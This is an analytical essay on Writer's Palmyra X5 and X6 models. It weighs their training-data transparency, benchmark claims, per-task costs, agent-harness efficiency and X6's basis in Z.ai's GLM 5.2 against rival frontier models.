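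Writer disclosed less about risks than OpenAI or Anthropic, which both published the results of risk tests when they released their models. Writer published its thresholds for blocking a release but not its test results, so outsiders can't tell how close X5 came to being blocked. For example, more than 3% toxic answers in testing would block a release, as would any memorised personal information that turned up in public benchmarks. Writer had also hired an outside firm to test for bias and other risks, but didn't name it.

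### Whether customers learn more than the public

A large customer can ask Writer for more information than it publishes. Writer told Stanford CRFM that it would give customers a technical report on X5's risks under a confidentiality agreement. That could be enough for a bank, whose reviewers need to see the results but don't need them to be public. The index can't count such a report, so it may understate what customers know. Writer said the report covers risks such as bias, accuracy and privacy, but didn't say that it names the sources of the training data.

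Habib had gone further in March 2025, saying that Writer could give customers access to the training data itself. A few months later, Writer told Stanford CRFM that "No third parties have access to the data used to build the model," citing confidentiality, security and the proprietary nature of its models. The index defines a third party as any financially independent organisation, which would include a customer. Habib may have meant an earlier model, or a description of the data instead of the data itself. But according to the written answer, a company like Goldman Sachs or UnitedHealthcare could not inspect X5's training data. It would have to rely on Writer's assurances, and Writer knows less about the data behind X6, which starts from another company's model.

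Customers may soon get some of this information about every vendor by law. The EU's AI Act requires developers that offer models in Europe to publish a summary of their training data, and Wan and colleagues expect this to raise scores. Frontier labs have had little reason to volunteer the information, with copyright holders suing several of them. Only 30% of the companies the researchers approached in 2025 agreed to submit reports, down from 74% the year before, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025).

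IBM weakens Habib's argument more than the frontier labs do. It earned every point on training data, including for naming its licensed sources, which no other company did. Its Granite models also have open weights, so customers can download one, keep it unchanged and run it wherever they like. Habib is right that most open-weight developers say little about their data, but IBM offers both open weights and detailed data disclosure. On this evidence, Granite is the better choice for a bank that cares most about where the training data came from, provided it is capable enough for the work.

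## Can Palmyra match frontier models, and why is the newest one built on another company's model?

Palmyra has come close to frontier models on selected tests, but all the published scores for Palmyra X6 come from Writer, which left newer frontier models out of its comparison. X6 is also built on GLM 5.2, a model from Z.ai, which hasn't disclosed the training data. By building on GLM, Writer gave up the argument of Habib's that was hardest to rebut, that the company could account for what its models were trained on.

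### Mollick's objection

In early 2024, VentureBeat asked Habib about Ethan Mollick's remark that the best general models beat specialised ones even in their specialties. Mollick had also warned companies that their private data might be less useful than they thought.

Mollick cited a paper about BloombergGPT, a 50-billion-parameter model that the financial-data company Bloomberg trained in 2023. About half of its training text was financial, much of it from Bloomberg's own archive. Within months, OpenAI's general-purpose GPT-4 outscored BloombergGPT on most of the financial tests researchers tried, including questions that require calculations from company reports.

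This is good evidence that private data can't make up for a much weaker model. Bloomberg's data may still have been useful, because OpenAI had also used far more computation, and GPT-4 might have done even better with Bloomberg's archive. The result therefore counts against pretraining a specialised model from scratch on a small budget, as Writer says it did with X5. It counts much less against post-training a strong general model for a particular job, as Writer did with X6.

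Habib's reply is that once a model is good enough, cost and ease of management decide the choice. Her argument depends on how good a model has to be, and Writer's own researchers have since published some evidence on that. *The Harness Effect* (Ali, Novik and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 22 business tasks. All six scored between 0.93 and 0.97 out of 1 on questions about the system's identity and limits, so a buyer could reasonably pick the cheapest. When the model had to delegate parts of a job to other agents and merge their results, X6 scored 0.86 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.85, but Google's cheaper Gemini Flash 3.5 scored only 0.45. Habib's reply works for the first kind of task, but a company still needs a model near the frontier for the second, which is closer to what Writer now sells.

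### Results before X6

The best and oldest independent evidence for Palmyra's quality comes from HELM Lite, a Stanford benchmark that tests models on a range of tasks after showing them a few examples in the prompt. GPT-4 ranked first overall when the results appeared, but Palmyra came first in machine translation. Percy Liang, who directs the Stanford centre behind the benchmark, said Palmyra X V2 and X V3 did well "despite being smaller models". Habib called Palmyra the top model "in production", a ranking that excluded OpenAI's previews of newer GPT-4 models.

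In October 2024, Writer reported that Palmyra X 004 ranked first "by a significant margin" on a leaderboard from the University of California, Berkeley, ahead of models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google. The leaderboard measures tool calling, which means picking the right software function for a request and filling in the right inputs. Agents depend on this skill, but a model can be good at it and still plan a long job badly.

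In April 2025, Writer claimed that X5 nearly matched frontier models at a lower price. It used an OpenAI test that hides eight identical requests in a very long conversation and asks the model to find a particular one. According to Writer's *Palmyra X5*, X5 scored 19.1%, compared with 20.25% for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and 17.63% for the older GPT-4o. X5 roughly matched GPT-4.1, but all three did badly, so a model that can take in a million tokens isn't necessarily reliable at finding things in them.

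Writer also said X5 cost three to four times less per token than GPT-4.1. VentureBeat reported that X5 was priced at $0.60 per million input tokens and $6 per million output tokens. OpenAI charged $2 and $8 for GPT-4.1. Writer's claim was therefore right for input tokens, but output tokens were only a quarter cheaper. Agents use far more input tokens than output tokens, so many customers would still have saved about as much as Writer said.

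X5 scored 79.6% overall on NC-Bench, a small independent benchmark, with 99% for using tools but only 67% for following rules and 57% for language. The tool-use score fits Writer's claims about agents, but the rule-following score is less encouraging for a company that wants its legal or brand guidelines obeyed every time.

### How Writer tested X6

Writer released X6 in August 2026 and aimed it at marketing and revenue teams, a narrower market than the banks and hospitals in Habib's earlier examples. Writer reported that X6 averaged 0.87 on nine evaluations of skills such as answering from company documents, using tools and keeping to a brand's voice. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.86, Claude Sonnet 4.6 0.85, GPT-5.5 0.80 and Gemini 3.1 0.77.

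Writer designed these evaluations around work its customers do, ran them itself, and post-trained X6 to do well on the same nine skills inside Writer's own agent software. That is a sensible way to build a product, and the scores may be a fair guide for someone who will use X6 in that software, but they are weak evidence that X6 matches Opus 4.8 anywhere else.

X6's lead of 0.01 over Opus 4.8 is also too small to mean anything. Ali and colleagues, who tested the same kinds of skills with language models as judges, treated a difference of 0.03 as a tie because they had only 22 tasks. Their nine scores for Gemini 3.1 average 0.80, while Writer published 0.77 at the launch. If the two figures come from separate runs, Gemini's average changed by 0.03 between them, three times X6's lead over Opus. X6's lead over GPT-5.5 is larger, at 0.07, but it still depends on Writer's choice of tasks and judges.

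Writer's published comparison was out of date on the day of the launch because it left out Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, was already using Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in late July. Anthropic's Fable 5 was available again because the US government had lifted its restrictions on the model, as CTech reported. X6 may be close to the frontier for marketing work, but Writer hasn't shown that it is.

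The most useful missing score is for GLM 5.2 itself, because without it nobody outside Writer can tell how much the post-training added. Ali and colleagues tested the previous version, GLM 5.1, whose nine scores average 0.76. X6 scores well above that, but some of the improvement must come from Z.ai, which trained GLM 5.2 specifically for long agent tasks.

### What a task costs

Suppose an agent reads 100,000 tokens and writes 10,000 while preparing a campaign brief. On X6, the input costs 100,000 × $2 ÷ 1,000,000, or $0.20, and the output costs 10,000 × $8 ÷ 1,000,000, or $0.08, for a total of $0.28. The table shows the same calculation for other models, using the prices Writer published when it launched X6, X5's original price, and Z.ai's own price for GLM 5.2.

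| Model | Input / output price per million tokens | Cost of the task |
|---|---|---|
| Palmyra X5 | $0.60 / $6 | $0.12 |
| GLM 5.2, from Z.ai | $1.40 / $4.40 | $0.18 |
| Palmyra X6 | $2 / $8 | $0.28 |
| Gemini 3.1 | $2.50 / $10 | $0.35 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | $3 / $15 | $0.45 |
| GPT-5.5 | $5 / $15 | $0.65 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $15 / $75 | $2.25 |

The price for Opus 4.8 is doubtful. SiliconANGLE gave it as $3 and $15, which is what Writer listed for Sonnet. Anthropic charged $15 and $75 for early Opus models but cut the price to $5 and $25 with Opus 4.5 in late 2025. At that rate the task would cost $0.75, so X6 would still be much cheaper, but by a factor of less than three instead of eight.

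X6 is cheaper than the frontier models in the table but more than twice as expensive as X5. Writer promoted X6 as a way to flatten costs, but customers moving up from X5 pay more per token. Its new agent software used 38% fewer tokens on average in the tests by Ali and colleagues, but with that saving the example would still cost about $0.17 on X6. X6 may well be worth the extra money if it finishes jobs that X5 couldn't.

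The frontier labs' prices are also falling. In September, Anthropic and OpenAI announced models that were more powerful and cheaper (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI announce more powerful (and cheaper) AI models*).

Writer's headline saving of 52% matches the drop in cost per task, from $0.25 to $0.12, that Ali and colleagues found when they ran X6 in the new version of Writer's agent software instead of the old one. It does not compare X6 with any of these rivals. The software, which they call the harness, controls what goes into each prompt, which tools the model can use and when to try again. In the new harness, X6 was 20% cheaper per task than Sonnet 4.6, which cost $0.15, and 8% cheaper than Gemini 3.1, which cost $0.13. GLM 5.1 was slightly cheaper than X6, at $0.11.

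The two X6 figures may not both describe the model Writer released. Ali and colleagues had run the old harness by 7 June, but Z.ai first offered GLM 5.2 to subscribers on 13 June, according to Lambert's *GLM-5.2 is the step change for open agents* (2026). Unless Writer had early access, the X6 tested with the old harness was built on a different model, and part of the 52% could come from changing the model.

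Their token counts also look wrong. They report an average of 8,800 tokens per task in the new harness. At X6's launch price, these would cost $0.07 even if the model had written all of them, but the reported cost was $0.12. The old harness resent a 49-kilobyte block of instructions, or roughly 12,000 tokens, at every step, so its reported average of 14,200 tokens would cover only one step. The counts probably leave out part of each task. The percentage savings could still be right if both harnesses' counts leave out the same part.

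### The harness argument

By July 2026 Habib was making much the same argument as these researchers. "Tokenomics is much more complex than just token price," she wrote in a post that The State of AI reported, and she called it a mistake to focus only on the models. She argued that a harness built for programming fetches the wrong material when used for marketing, and that the customer pays for every retry.

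The experiment supports her main point. Every model cost at least 33% less to run in the new harness, while average quality barely changed, from 0.78 to 0.81. One improvement is the order of the prompt. An agent sends the model most of the same text at every step, and providers charge about a tenth of the normal price for text they have just processed, as long as the beginning of the prompt is identical. The new harness therefore puts everything that stays the same first and everything that changes, such as the time and the current plan, at the end. It also summarises old steps instead of resending them in full.

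Ali and colleagues go further and conclude that the harness affected cost more than the choice of model did. This was true in the old harness, where switching from the most expensive model to the cheapest saved 36%. In the new harness, switching from Sonnet 4.6 to the weaker Gemini Flash 3.5 saved 53%, more than the average saving from changing the harness.

If Habib is right about the harness, though, that is a reason to buy Writer's software but not to run Palmyra in it, since Sonnet 4.6 also got 39% cheaper in the harness.

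### Why GLM 5.2?

Writer said it chose GLM 5.2 because it was "the strongest available open-weight model". That was about right when Z.ai released it in June. It ranked first among open models and third among all available models on an index compiled by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, according to the DeepLearning.AI article *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, called it "as good as the currently available models from OpenAI and Anthropic", but he said so while US restrictions still kept Claude Fable off the market.

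The description may have been out of date by August. Scientific American reported that the Chinese company Moonshot AI unveiled a larger rival, Kimi K3, on 17 July and planned to release its weights by 27 July. Z.ai replaced GLM 5.2 with GLM 5.3 the day after X6 came out, according to SemiAnalysis' *GLM-5.2 / GLM-5.3*. Writer can repeat its post-training on a newer base, which is much easier than pretraining another model of its own.

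Habib's remarks at the launch were about cost. "The enterprise is absolutely sick of chasing the next benchmark," she said, according to The Next Web's *Writer bets on cheaper AI agents with Palmyra X6*. "They want flattening cost." Those remarks don't explain why Writer stopped relying on its own pretraining, or how the change fits with what she had said about open weights a year earlier.

Building on another company's model still makes good business sense, because this time Z.ai had already paid for the pretraining. GLM 5.2 has about 744 billion parameters and accepts a million tokens, and its MIT licence lets anyone use and modify it commercially. Other companies were making similar choices. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) described a shift from premium models to cheaper Chinese ones that was under way before Kimi K3 appeared.

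Writer also controls where the model runs. Il Sole 24 Ore points out that a company using Z.ai's own service may be sending its documents to servers under foreign rules. Writer runs X6 entirely on American infrastructure, according to VentureBeat's *Writer says its new Palmyra X6 model cuts AI agent costs*. This addresses the concern that using a Chinese model could send customers' data to China.

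### The training data

Running X6 in America doesn't reveal what GLM 5.2 was trained on. Habib's 2025 objection to open weights, that Writer couldn't vouch for data it didn't know, now applies to Writer's own flagship. Writer told Stanford CRFM that X5 was not derived from any other model, so it could in principle vouch for all of that model's training, whereas with X6 it can vouch only for the post-training it did itself.

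Post-training doesn't fix this. Writer used a small synthetic dataset and anchored supervised fine-tuning. Ordinary fine-tuning can make a model lose some of its general ability, and anchoring limits how far the model drifts from the original. This is a sensible way to preserve GLM 5.2's strengths, but it also preserves the rest of what the model learned, including anything from data that a customer would object to.

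Either knowing the pretraining data matters less than Habib said, or X6 fails a test she set for other companies' models. Writer could reasonably defend X6 for marketing teams by saying that marketing copy needs less scrutiny than a lending decision. But at the launch, AlShikh still described Writer's customers as "highly regulated enterprises", the group Habib had in mind when she raised the problem. Writer says X6 was the least politically biased model it tested, which is useful to know about its answers but doesn't show where its training text came from.

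Some customers will also object to the supplier, Z.ai. *Chinese Z.ai's latest model tops AI ranking charts* (James, 2026) describes the company as blacklisted. The US government added it to the Entity List in January 2025. The listing restricts American exports to Z.ai but doesn't forbid American companies to use its models, though a bank or defence contractor may still have its own rules against using them.

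Customers can also download GLM 5.2 for free and adapt it to their own work, as Writer did, or pay Z.ai about a third less than X6 costs in the example above. Few marketing departments would want to run it themselves, because the weights alone take up about 1.5 terabytes at 16-bit precision, or the memory of 19 Nvidia H100s, and someone has to maintain the system afterwards. Habib's old point about upkeep still holds, and it may now be the best reason to buy X6. But it is also a reason to pay any of the many other companies that can adapt and run an open model.

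### Rivals' models on Writer's platform

Writer's customers don't have to use Palmyra. Since the X6 launch, administrators have been able to turn on models from providers such as Anthropic and OpenAI in Writer Agent, and users can pick one at the start of a session. A company can also connect models it already uses through Microsoft Azure, Amazon Bedrock or Nvidia's NIM service. Ali and colleagues recommended making the new harness generally available with two models, X6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

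This is good for customers, who can give routine work to X6 and keep a stronger model for harder jobs without changing vendor. It also makes it harder to defend Habib's older claim that Writer needs its own model to control what customers experience. Writer's researchers designed the harness not to depend on which model is running, and present this as one of its main advantages.

Writer also argues that the big labs have little reason to help customers use fewer tokens, because they earn more when customers use more. The argument has some merit, but Writer also charges by the token for X6, so it has the same incentive. Being able to choose between models protects customers better, because they can run the same task on X6 and on Claude and compare the bills.
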